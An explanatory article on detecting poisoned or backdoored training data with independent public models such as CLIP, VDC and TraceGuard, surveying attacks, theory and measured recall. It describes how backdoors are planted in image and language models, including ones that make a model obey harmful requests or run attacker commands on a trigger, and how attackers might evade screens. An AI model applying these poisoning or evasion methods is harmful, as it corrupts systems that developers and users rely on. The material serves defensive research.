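# Screening training data for poison with an independent public model: how it works and how well it holds up against adaptive attackers

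## Poisoned training data and a defender who cannot see the attacker's model

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, distinguishes attacks that make a model worse overall from attacks that change its answers only on inputs the attacker cares about. A model with a targeted fault can still do well on ordinary tests, so its owner may never notice the fault.

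One proposed defence screens the data before training. The trainer uses a public model, already trained by a third party, to give every example a suspicion score, then removes the most suspicious ones. The attacker did not use this public model to make the poison, and it is not the model under attack, so it is not obvious that its scores would be useful.

Suppose a company is training a classifier to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs, and some of its training photographs come from outside the company. An attacker contributes photographs of stop signs with a small yellow square stuck on them, all labelled "speed limit". The model learns to connect the square with that label. It still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, but it classifies a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. A backdoor is a planted behaviour like this one that appears only in response to a chosen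 signal. The signal, here the yellow square, is called the trigger.

A person looking through the photographs could catch that attack, because a stop sign with the wrong label is easy to spot. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct, so that clue is missing. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works for images. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and uses them to classify the picture. The attacker takes a correctly labelled picture and changes its pixels too slightly for a person to see, but in a way that moves its features close to those of another picture, the target, which the attacker wants the model to misclassify. After training, the model assigns the poisoned pictures' label to that whole region of feature space, including the target. In data that pairs images with captions,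 the equivalent of a correct label is a caption that fits what the picture shows.

Text poison can be crude and still work. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built documents that consist of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. A language model trained on enough of these documents writes normally until the trigger appears in a prompt, and then produces nonsense. In another of their experiments, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused, whenever the trigger followed the request.

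### Why outside data is exposed

Conventional computer security tries to keep strangers out, but Goldblum and colleagues observe that dataset builders often accept data from them, because large models need more data than anyone can write or check by hand.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an attacker could get chosen content into training datasets. Large image-text datasets usually circulate as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on domains whose registration has lapsed, so anyone who buys one of these domains controls what later users download from it. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million image-caption pairs. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000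 images. In a simulated attack on a private copy of the data, replacing only 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, changed the trained model's label for a chosen picture 60% of the time, even though the attacker could not change the captions.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because training sets draw on periodic snapshots of it, and a malicious edit can survive in a snapshot even if a moderator reverts it minutes later. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used dataset for training language models.

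Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already exploited the lapsed domains and found none. Six of the datasets they studied later adopted the integrity checks they recommended. These checks stop someone from swapping a picture after the curator has listed it, but they don't catch content that was already malicious when the curator first collected it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work by Graf and colleagues showing that poisoned text can get into realistic web-crawl pipelines. Cinà and colleagues count Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from its users, among the smaller systems that have already been poisoned.

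Hu and colleagues treat the datasets for later training stages as private, curated and usually safe. Souly and colleagues are less sure, because developers often buy such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Researchers have studied that route much less than poisoning through the open web.

### Three models, and what the defender knows

Poisoning and screening can involve three separate models. The *crafting model* is the one the attacker used to make or choose the poison. The *trained model* is the one the defender is about to train and the attacker hopes to influence. The *screening model*, or surrogate, is the independent public model the defender uses to score the data before training. Some poison is made without a crafting model. For example, Souly and colleagues generated the gibberish in their documents by drawing tokens (words or fragments of words) at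 random.

A black-box defender sees the training data but doesn't know which model the attacker used to craft the poison, or the method. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on screening image-text data, describes this position in detail. The defender has the whole corpus and may use public pre-trained encoders, which are networks that turn an image or a text into a list of numbers for comparison. The defender also has ample computing power, as long as the computation needed for screening grows no faster than the square of the number of examples.

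The defender has no examples labelled clean or poisoned, and does not know whether the corpus contains poison, how much there is, or what behaviour the attacker wants. The trained model does not exist yet, so the defender cannot test it or inspect its gradients, which show how each example would change the model. Without the poison rate, the defender also cannot decide in advance how much data to remove. Removing the highest-scoring 1% of examples would be far too little for a heavily poisoned corpus and would needlessly discard clean examples from a lightly poisoned one.

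Li and colleagues assume a much better-informed attacker, who knows the trained model's architecture and objective, the sources of the data, the published defences and, in some tests, the screen itself. The one firm restriction is that the attacker can act only through the data, not through the training procedure or the finished model.

Other detectors first train a model on the suspect data and then examine what it has learned. Activation clustering and spectral methods search the model's internal representations for a group of examples that stands apart. A more recent method, BYE, fine-tunes the model the defender wants to protect and then sorts the examples by the model's attention patterns. A model trained on the poison may respond to it more distinctly than an outside model would. However, these methods require a training run on untrusted data, which is tolerable for a small fine-tuning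 job but very expensive for pretraining a large model.

Audits come later still, once the model is finished. Auditors check whether somebody has tampered with it, or try to reconstruct the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), for example, applies model diffing, the comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning, to backdoor detection. An auditor has to find a behaviour that stays hidden until the trigger appears, and ordinary testing helps very little. Hu and colleagues compared poisoned language models with an unpoisoned one of the same size, 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). After pretraining, the poisoned and unpoisoned models averaged 58.5% and 58.3% on standard benchmarks. On a test set of ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned models produced the attacker's command in 0.0% of samples. Screening the data before training avoids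 this search because it needs neither the finished model nor the trigger.

Attackers were the first to use surrogate models. An attacker who cannot see the model a company will train can obtain a similar one, make poison that works on it, and rely on the poison working on the company's model too. Cinà and colleagues found that most black-box poisoning attacks up to that time worked this way. Goldblum and colleagues report that two methods, MetaPoison and Witches' Brew, succeeded against Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose internals the researchers could not inspect. But attacks that rely on matching features, like the clean-label example above, proved unreliable when the attacker did not know the target model's architecture and training settings.

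Like the attacker, a defender who screens training data with a public model cannot see the other side's model and uses a stand-in. The defence relies on traces of the poison carrying over from the crafting model to the screening model. The attack relied on the poison's effect carrying over between models, but that does not guarantee that its traces will too.

### Measuring a screen

Recall is the share of poisoned examples that a screen removes, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it removes. Researchers can calculate either one only when they know which examples are poisoned, usually because they planted the poison themselves.

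The attack success rate instead measures how often the trained model shows the attacker's intended behaviour when someone tests for it. The rate depends on what counts as a success. Hu and colleagues gave their model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the attacker's command. That makes sense where a single success does the damage, but it gives a higher rate than one attempt per prompt would.

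Many detection studies also report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a score ranks a random poisoned item above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. The AUC doesn't require deciding how much data to remove, which makes it useful for comparing scores but a little misleading for anyone who has to use them. Even an AUC of 0.99 means that, on average, 1% of the clean items look more suspicious than a poisoned one. In a dataset of a million examples, that is about 10,000 clean items.

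When poison is rare, even a screen that catches nearly all of it can remove mostly clean examples. Li and colleagues report that TraceGuard averages 98.4% recall and a 5.4% false positive rate across 19 attack configurations. Given a million examples of which 250 are poisoned, a screen with those rates removes 0.984 × 250 = 246 poisoned examples and 0.054 × 999,750, or about 54,000, clean ones. Under 0.5% of the removed examples are poisoned, so anyone checking them by hand would go through some 220 for each poisoned one. The second column repeats the calculation for a corpus that is 1% poison.

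| In a corpus of one million examples | 250 poisoned (0.025%) | 10,000 poisoned (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples removed | 246 | 9,840 |
| Clean examples removed | about 54,000 | about 53,500 |
| Share of removals that is poison | 0.45% | 15.5% |
| Poisoned examples left behind | 4 | 160 |

With a poison rate *p*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the share of removed data that is poison equals *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With the recall and false positive rate used here, this share reaches one half only when about 5.2% of the corpus is poison, far above the rates that worry people who train on web data.

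Both columns are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that recall and the false positive rate stay constant as the amount of poison changes, and there is good reason to doubt that. In their main comparison, Li and colleagues' screen caught all the poison from the BadCLIP++ attack. When they varied the amount of poison, the screen caught none at the four nonzero rates they tested below 5%, though it still discarded 10% of each corpus. The false positive rate also varied. On clean corpora, the screen removed 5% to 10% of the data from single sources and 20% of a mixture of sources.

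The importance of the lost clean data depends on its source. A trainer with billions of scraped captions may hardly miss 5% of them, but a buyer of expensive expert-written examples probably will. The removal of an example is very weak evidence about the person who supplied it, and Li and colleagues warn against treating it as proof of malice.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

The figure of 250 in the calculation comes from Souly and colleagues. Earlier studies of language-model pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is a huge amount of text, so the threat seemed to shrink as models grew.

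Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or half or double that amount for some of the smaller models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 of the gibberish documents into the data at random positions and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. To detect the backdoor, they measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50.

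With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, and the rise was above 200. With 100 documents, the team saw no success. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data but was no safer. When the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public chat model, the attack success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and it barely changed when they raised the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One likely reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, the 2025 International AI Safety Report says the result undermines the idea that bigger datasets dilute poison.

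The base rate gets worse for a screen as the corpus grows. If the attacker still needs only 250 documents when the corpus reaches a billion, a screen with the rates used above would discard 54 million clean documents to remove the same 246 poisoned ones.

The figure of 250 documents applies to simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish, and should not be generalised to all attacks. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that normally follows. Hu and colleagues did put their models through such later stages, all on clean data, and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1% poison in the pretraining data, the strongest version of the attack still succeeded on 92.7% of triggered prompts after this training. They also tested a weaker version at lower poisoning rates, in single runs. Its success rate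 fell from 20.0% at 0.1% poison to 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the corpus), compared with zero when the trigger was absent. Ten times the number of documents that sufficed for gibberish therefore had only a small effect here. Because the corpus size stayed the same, these runs cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their percentage.

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, a screen should be judged by how many it leaves behind, which is *n*(1 − *r*) for *n* planted examples and recall *r*. Against an attacker who plants only 250 documents, even 60% recall would leave 100, the number that failed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Against 10,000 planted documents, getting down to 100 takes 99% recall, and the 98.4% screen leaves 160, which is between the number that failed and the number that worked.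 The attacker chooses *n*, and the defender does not know it. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall.

This arithmetic also assumes that every missed example is equally harmful, which some evidence contradicts. TraceGuard found 91.3% of the poison in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the 8.7% it missed was almost as effective as the full set. When Li and colleagues removed the examples it had found and trained a model on the rest of the corpus, the attack success rate was 79.0%, compared with 81.2% when they removed nothing and 1.6% when they removed all the poison.

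## Why a public model might expose poison made for another model

The case for screening data with an unrelated public model rests on four premises:

1. Poison that works must push training in a common direction.
2. This push leaves a pattern in the data that an independently trained model can register.
3. Clean data rarely shows the same pattern.
4. The attacker cannot erase the pattern without weakening the attack.

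The screen works only if all four conditions hold. The first follows fairly directly from how training works, but the other three depend on the data, the attack and the public model.

### Working poison must push training in a common direction

Training lowers a model's loss, a measure of its error on the training examples. Each example has a gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how the example's loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. A training step averages these gradients and moves the parameters a short distance in the direction opposite to the average.

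The attacker's goal has a loss too, which is low when the model behaves as the attacker wants. Let *G* be the gradient of that loss, *g*ᵢ the gradient of training example *i*, *N* the number of examples and *η* the step size. One step changes the parameters by −(*η*/*N*) Σ *g*ᵢ. Over such a short distance the attacker's loss is nearly a straight slope, so it changes by about

−*η* × (1/*N*) Σ (*g*ᵢ · *G*)

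The dot product *g*ᵢ · *G* is positive when training on example *i* moves the model towards the attacker's goal, and negative when it moves the model away. The attacker makes progress only if the average dot product is positive.

Suppose a step uses 10,000 examples, and the clean ones oppose the attacker slightly, with an average dot product of −0.01. If 100 examples are poisoned, the 9,900 clean ones contribute −99 in total, so the poisoned ones must average more than 0.99 to outweigh them. The required average rises about tenfold when the number of poisoned examples falls to a tenth, from 0.09 with 1,000 poisoned examples to 9.99 with only 10.

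Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) observed this push directly in *Witches' Brew*. Their attack makes correctly labelled images whose gradients point the same way as the gradient of the attacker's loss. They prove that if the two stay aligned and the steps are small enough, every ordinary training step also lowers the attacker's loss. They could optimise the alignment for only one fixed set of parameters, but it stayed positive throughout when they trained a new network on the poisoned data. On clean data it turned negative after the early phase, so ordinary training worked against the attacker.

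Li and colleagues extend the argument from one step to a whole training run and base TraceGuard on the result. They group the poisoned examples by the pattern they share, such as a trigger or a link between two concepts. For an attack to succeed, at least one pattern must have an influence of (*κ* − |*R*|) / (*εm*) or more, where *κ* is the smallest change in behaviour that counts as success, *ε* is the poisoned fraction of the data, *m* is the number of patterns, and *R* is whatever the first-order estimate leaves out. With *κ* = 1, |*R*| = 0.2, 1% poison and one pattern, this minimum is 80 in arbitrary units. It rises to 800 at 0.1% poison, and drops to 20 if the attacker spreads the 1% over four patterns.

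Li and colleagues assume that *R*, which includes interactions between examples and the error from treating a curved loss as linear, is smaller than *κ*. This is the weak point, because it is a substantial assumption for a large network trained over thousands of steps.

Both formulas contain the poison's share of the data, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters. These are compatible if clean examples barely move the model towards or away from the attacker's goal. Training on a larger corpus takes more steps, but each poisoned example still affects the model once, and the clean examples do little to cancel that effect. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves a similar result for a simple family of classifiers. If the trigger uses features that are always zero in clean data, a sufficient number of poisoned examples plants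 the backdoor regardless of how many clean examples there are.

A common direction can also be faint in each example. Imagine 100 poisoned examples whose gradients all have length 1, with a component of only 0.1 towards the attacker's goal and the rest in unrelated directions. Any two of them have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), so comparing pairs would barely reveal the shared direction. When all 100 are averaged, the unrelated parts shrink to about a tenth of their length, while the shared part keeps its full length. The first premise therefore guarantees a collective effect, even if no single poisoned example looks odd or closely resembles another.

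### An independent model must be able to register the pattern

A defender who screens before training cannot compute the trained model's gradients. Li and colleagues look for a substitute by splitting the gradient into parts. For a linear layer, the similarity of two examples' gradients equals the similarity of their representations (the numbers that enter the layer) multiplied by the similarity of the changes to the layer's output that would reduce the model's error on each example. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.9 give a gradient similarity of 0.72, but if the representation similarity drops to 0.1, the gradient similarity drops to 0.09.

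Poisoned examples with the same goal should require similar changes in the output. A public encoder can estimate whether their representations are also similar if it places examples in roughly the same relation to one another as the trained model will. This is plausible for models that learned from similar data, but it does not follow from the algebra. For text, the poison might instead leave a trace in the probabilities that language models from different families assign to the same examples.

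Much of the reason for optimism comes from work on attacks. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, asked when an attack made on one model works on another. They used a different gradient, which shows how a model's loss changes when someone alters the input instead of the parameters. For a small alteration made with a surrogate, the damage to the target model is about

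(size of the alteration) × (size of the target's gradient) × (cosine between the two models' gradients)

At a cosine of 1, the attack does as much damage as one made on the target itself. At 0.5 it does half as much, and at 0 it does nothing. The same reasoning applies to poison if the loss is the target model's loss on clean test data after training on the poisoned set.

In experiments on handwritten digits and faces, Demontis and colleagues found that poison transferred better between models whose gradients were more closely aligned. The best surrogates usually had about the same complexity as the target. But the classifiers were small, the digit experiments used 500 training examples, and the attacks aimed to make the whole model worse, so backdoors in large networks may behave differently.

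#### Attacks and traces can transfer separately

None of this shows whether a screen works. Detection transfers only if the screening model's scores still separate poisoned examples from clean ones. The scores can fail to separate them when the attack transfers, and can still separate them when it doesn't.

Geiping and colleagues made poison with one network design, ResNet-18, and trained networks of several designs on it. The attack succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18 and carried over well to MobileNet-V2 (36%) but badly to VGG11 (8%). Yet filters that look for outliers did little better than guessing, even when they used the features of a model trained on the poison, because the poisoned images were spread out like clean ones.

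Public models can also miss effective poison. Li and colleagues tested a filter that uses a public model to check how well each image matches its text. It found none of the poison from Shadowcast, an attack that succeeded 97% of the time. In contrast, TraceGuard removed every example poisoned by CorruptEncoder, an attack that worked only 0.02% of the time without any defence. TraceGuard had detected a real difference between poisoned and clean data, but that difference had almost no effect on the trained model.

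A defender therefore can't choose a screening model just by checking which known attacks work on it. The success rates of 8% on VGG11 and 36% on MobileNet-V2 don't show which network would be the better screen.

Li and colleagues also compared their public-encoder measurements with each example's influence, estimated from gradients of models trained on the poisoned data. For an attack called BadCLIP, the best measurement ranked examples in much the same order as estimated influence, with a correlation of 0.76. For Text-Guided Backdoor, the correlations were only −0.05 to 0.26, yet removing the examples that TraceGuard selected suppressed the attack almost as well as removing all the poison. The gradient estimate covered one layer and one stated objective, so it may have missed part of the poison's influence. The screen may also have found the poison by some sign unrelated to influence, in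 which case the first premise would explain little of its success.

### Clean data may show the same pattern

A pattern is useful for screening only if clean examples seldom have it. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The labels were still correct, and hats appear in ordinary photographs. A model trained on the altered set was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else.

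Some triggers arise without anyone planting them. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet answer "tennis ball", and researchers had earlier found that antlers have a similar effect for "deer" in a smaller dataset. A hat planted as a trigger works the same way, except that an attacker put the link in the training data. A screen that removed every strong link between a feature and a label would discard much of what the model is supposed to learn.

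Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem that supports a similar worry in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They give the detector the exact probability distribution of clean data, which is more than any public model could supply, and require the poison's distribution to overlap very little with it. Even so, if the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and poison on which it does no better than guessing. This holds whether the detector judges a whole dataset or a single example.

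When the number of possible examples is finite, detection becomes possible in principle, but it usually requires far too many training examples to be practical. For an error rate of 10% and an overlap of at most 0.1%, Pichler and colleagues calculate that a universal detector would need at least 10^3697 training examples for the tiny colour images of CIFAR-10. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is about ten. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves a related result, that no method can be uniformly good at recognising data from a different source than the training data if the range of possible sources is broad enough.

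These results rule out a universal detector, but a practical screen doesn't have to be universal. Pichler and colleagues prove that every detector does badly in some case, but they don't provide one attack that defeats all detectors. They also count any sufficiently different data as poison, even if training on it wouldn't benefit the attacker. The first premise narrows the problem to poison that works. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can succeed in specific settings if they rely on assumptions about the attacker or the data.

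Khaddaj and colleagues propose one such assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. Measuring strength this way requires training models on the suspect data, which is a problem for a screen. To illustrate the measure on a single poisoned dataset, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

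Using a public model requires a less demanding assumption, which has two parts: in the model's features, clean examples should resemble the data it was trained on, and working poison should not. The first part depends on how similar the two datasets are, and on whether the same poison also reached the public model's training data, in which case the poison might look normal. The second part is harder to defend. A good public model has been trained on many pictures of hats, so a hat will not look unusual in its features. At best, the model could help a screen detect that hats appear on cats unusually often, which might also be true of a harmless photo collection.

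Manoj and Blum give a formal reason for some hope that screening can work. They define memorization capacity as the number of separate groups of unusual inputs that a type of model could label in any way while still classifying ordinary data perfectly. In their setting, a backdoor is possible exactly when the attacker's triggers can produce at least one such group. Under this definition, these inputs have zero probability in clean data, so a sufficiently informed screen always has something to find. But the definition excludes triggers like the hat, which occur naturally.

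They also show that outside knowledge can help a defender detect poison. Suppose the defender knows that a clean gap separates the two classes and that the trigger moves an example by no more than the width of that gap. If the data contains enough poison, no classifier that respects the gap can fit every example, and this failure reveals that the data is contaminated. A public model would have to provide similar knowledge, but nobody has specified that knowledge as precisely.

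They also show that, under their assumptions, filtering out poison is nearly equivalent to robust generalisation, which means learning a classifier that stays accurate whichever permitted trigger someone applies. A good enough filter makes it possible to learn such a classifier, and a method that learns one despite a given share of poison can be turned into a filter that works against half that share. Filtering is therefore not an easy way to avoid the problem of learning safely from poisoned data.

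The equivalence applies only indirectly to a public-model screen. Manoj and Blum assume that the learner knows the full set of possible triggers, which a black-box defender does not. Their guarantee also requires training against all those triggers after filtering, whereas a company would normally screen its data and then train as usual. On the other hand, their learner has no public model trained on separate data, and the theorem places no limit on how much such a model might help.

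The third premise depends on how often clean data shows the pattern, which researchers often haven't measured. Pichler and colleagues note that almost all studies of backdoor detection test only models that contain a backdoor, and so never report how often a detector flags a clean model. When Li and colleagues screened a clean mixture of sources, they lost 41% of the examples from one source and 6% from another, so the third premise fails badly for some ordinary data.

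### Hiding the pattern must weaken the attack

An attacker who knows what a screen measures will try to change it. The fourth premise is that doing so weakens the poison, because the same properties that expose the poison also make it work. Li and colleagues chose their measurements with this in mind. The premise doesn't hold for every property. For instance, an attacker can often restore the match between an image and its caption without reducing the poison's influence.

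To refute the premise, an attacker needs poison that the screen no longer finds but that succeeds as often as before, without using more poisoned examples. Lower recall alone would not refute it, because the changes that hid the poison may also have made it ineffective. Researchers therefore have to train a model on the altered poison without screening and measure the attack success rate again. If the success rate falls along with recall, the result supports the premise, though a more skilful attacker might still hide the poison without making it less effective.

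The influence argument gives weaker protection than it appears to, because the attacker must preserve the poison's effect on the trained model, while the screen measures features of a public one. The attacker can therefore make any change that alters those features but leaves the effect on the trained model intact. Pichler and colleagues construct a simple case with a detector that reduces each example to a single number and checks whether those numbers have their usual distribution. The attacker altered half of 150 examples in a way that kept the distribution the same, and the classifier's decisions still changed. A public model's features describe an example in much more detail than one number does, but they still omit some information.

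The premise is probably false in its strict form. Khaddaj and colleagues cite an earlier attack that succeeded while evading defences that separate poisoned from clean examples inside a network. When Li and colleagues tested attackers who knew about TraceGuard, evading it greatly weakened some attacks but not others.

A screen could still be worthwhile under a weaker version, in which evading it usually makes the attack harder. As a rough first-order estimate, if clean data is neutral and hiding the pattern halves each example's push, the attacker needs about twice as many examples. That may be a serious obstacle for someone who must infiltrate a contractor to plant each example, but a much smaller one for an attacker who can cheaply buy lapsed domains.

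## Checking whether images and their labels agree

The simplest check uses a public model to test whether a label fits its picture. In the stop-sign example, a model that was never trained on the yellow square can still flag a photograph of a stop sign labeled "speed limit".

Defenders usually use CLIP, a public model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million image-caption pairs, so that each image's vector would be close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions. To score a labelled image, a defender writes the label as a short sentence, such as "a photo of a stop sign", encodes both, and computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The defender treats the pair as suspicious if the similarity is low.

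Dataset builders already use this test, called CLIPScore filtering, to remove poor captions. The curators of LAION-400M ran a CLIP filter over the whole collection. The filter doesn't protect against someone who buys a lapsed domain and swaps the picture after the filter has run, unless the person downloading the data scores every pair again.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use a more informative score for data whose labels come from a fixed list. CLIP compares the picture *x* with every label on the list, and the similarities become probabilities that add up to one. The suspicion score of the given label *y* is

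*S* = −log *p*(*y* | *x*)

Suppose CLIP assigns a photograph of a stop sign a probability of 0.9 for "stop sign" and 0.02 for "speed limit". The photograph scores −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11 with its correct label and −log 0.02 ≈ 3.91, about 37 times as much, with the attacker's label, "speed limit". Blind guessing among ten labels, for comparison, would give each a probability of 0.1 and a score of 2.30.

Free-form captions don't come from a list, so there is no obvious set of alternatives to compare them with. Screens for web data therefore usually rely on the similarity between image and caption alone, which requires a cut-off.

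### Asking questions about the picture

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, replaced the single similarity with a short interrogation. VDC, the "versatile data cleanser", works in three steps:

1. ChatGPT writes four to six questions for each label, all of which should get a "yes" if the label is right. For "airplane", one question is whether the object is designed to fly. VDC adds two general requests for a description of the picture.
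2. InstructBLIP, a public model that accepts both images and text, answers every question about the picture.
3. VDC checks the answers. It looks for "yes" or "no" in replies to the specific questions, and ChatGPT judges whether each general description refers to the same thing as the label. The score is the share of answers that fit, and VDC discards the example if the score is below 0.5.

With six questions, a picture with two fitting answers scores 0.33 and goes, while one with three scores 0.5 and stays.

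Zhu and colleagues tested VDC on CIFAR-10, on 100 ImageNet classes, and on ten dog breeds from ImageNet. They used six backdoor attacks, with triggers ranging from a white square to a slight warping of the whole image. They also tested plain CLIP similarity with a cut-off of 0.2. The table shows averages across the six attacks, with 9% to 10% of the data poisoned.

| Dataset | CLIP recall | CLIP false positives | VDC recall | VDC false positives |
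|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.5% | 2.0% | 99.9% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 78.5% | 1.8% | 99.9% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet, ten dog breeds | 8.4% | 3.2% | 98.7% | 4.1% |

Plain CLIP did worst on the dogs, probably because "a photo of a beagle" fits a picture of any dog well enough to score above a fixed cut-off. The probability score, which compares the ten breeds with one another, would have been a fairer test of CLIP.

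VDC's recall barely changed with the trigger, while that of SPECTRE, one of the spectral methods, ranged from 8% to 97% on the same CIFAR-10 attacks. VDC also kept its recall above 99% when Zhu and colleagues cut the poison in CIFAR-10 to 0.9%, because it judges each example separately. This is an advantage over screens that look for patterns across a dataset, which may have too few poisoned examples to work with when poison is rare. Cleaning CIFAR-10 with VDC cut the average attack success rate against models trained on it from 98.0% to 1.6%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images.

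The method detects wrong labels whether they come from an attacker or an honest mistake. When Zhu and colleagues mislabelled 40% of the data at random or by a fixed rule, without adding a trigger, VDC found 92% to 99.6% of the errors. A trainer will usually want to remove those examples too.

The number of model queries is a bigger obstacle. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 small training pictures, but to screen them VDC needs 300,000 answers from InstructBLIP and 100,000 judgements from ChatGPT. It needs few specific questions there because all pictures with the same label share them. Captions from the web are nearly all different, so each would need its own questions.

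MFBD ("model-free backdoor defense"; Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent method in the same family. Li and colleagues describe it as using pre-trained vision-language models to find conflicts between a picture's content and its text, but they did not include it in their comparison of filters.

### Poison whose label is right

All six attacks in the VDC experiments changed the label. One of them, SIG, adds faint stripes to pictures, and its inventors designed it to work without relabelling. Zhu and colleagues relabelled the pictures, so VDC's 99.8% recall on SIG in CIFAR-10 does not measure how well it detects the original clean-label version. They state that VDC is unsuitable for detecting clean-label attacks.

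Suppose the attacker puts the yellow square only on photographs of real speed-limit signs and leaves the label "speed limit" alone. Because the label is correct, CLIP still assigns it a high probability, and InstructBLIP still answers "yes" when asked whether the sign shows a number. But during training the model may learn to associate the square with "speed limit", in which case it will misread a stop sign that carries one. A stronger public model would not help, because it would also confirm the label.

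Xu and colleagues therefore added a second score. They train an ordinary classifier on the suspect data and, after five passes through it, compute the same negative logarithm using the classifier's probabilities. A trigger is an easy cue, so the classifier quickly learns to assign high probability to the labels of pictures that contain it, which makes their scores unusually low. These low scores suggest a trigger in a correctly labeled picture, whereas a high CLIP score suggests a wrong label.

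Each score covers a weakness of the other. The FLIP and GCB attacks change only labels, so there is no visible trigger for a classifier to learn quickly. Anti-Backdoor Learning, an older defence that relies on how fast training loss falls, cut the success rates of three clean-label attacks to 5.2% or less but left FLIP and GCB at 99.6% and 100%. CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense reduced all five to 0.5% or less.

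Only the CLIP score is a transferred screen. The other score requires training a classifier on untrusted data, which took 997 of the roughly 1,155 seconds the whole defence needed on CIFAR-10. The defence flags the 10% of examples with the highest CLIP scores and the 10% with the lowest classifier scores, then retrains the classifier to forget the flagged examples and imitate CLIP's answers on them. Because these shares are fixed, it flags between 10% and 20% of any dataset, even a clean one. With the defence in place, the average success rate of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 was 0.2%, but this reflects both scores and the retraining, so it doesn't show how well the CLIP score works alone.

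Results on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits, give some indication of how the defence's two halves work separately. CLIP identifies only 13.4% of the digits correctly, barely better than guessing among ten. BPP, an attack that changes labels, still succeeded 100% of the time after the defence. The success rates of two other attacks fell to 0.1% and 8.6%, which Xu and colleagues credit to the classifier's score.

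The same group has since moved towards relying on an outside model. In *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that defences for a finished model are fragile when they depend on that model's own corrupted workings. They use an independent vision-language model to check inputs as they reach the finished model, but not to screen training data.

Other researchers have tried using CLIP to detect the trigger itself. They tune text prompts on images known to be clean or triggered, then test whether the prompts also detect triggers they were not tuned on. In principle, this could catch clean-label poison because the detector no longer depends on a wrong label. However, the tuning needs labelled examples of poison, which a black-box defender doesn't have, and a new kind of trigger may look nothing like the old ones.

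### How agreement tests did against 19 attacks

In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested two baselines for TraceGuard, CLIPScore filtering and VDC, against 19 attacks. The attacks targeted the training of CLIP-like models and the fine-tuning of models that answer questions about pictures or write captions. On average, CLIPScore detected 36.5% of the poison with a false positive rate of 4.6%, and VDC detected 46.9% with a false positive rate of 23.0%.

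| Attack | CLIPScore recall | VDC recall | VDC false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Poisoning | 100.0% | 32.0% | 31.0% |
| MM-Poison | 99.7% | 99.2% | 10.1% |
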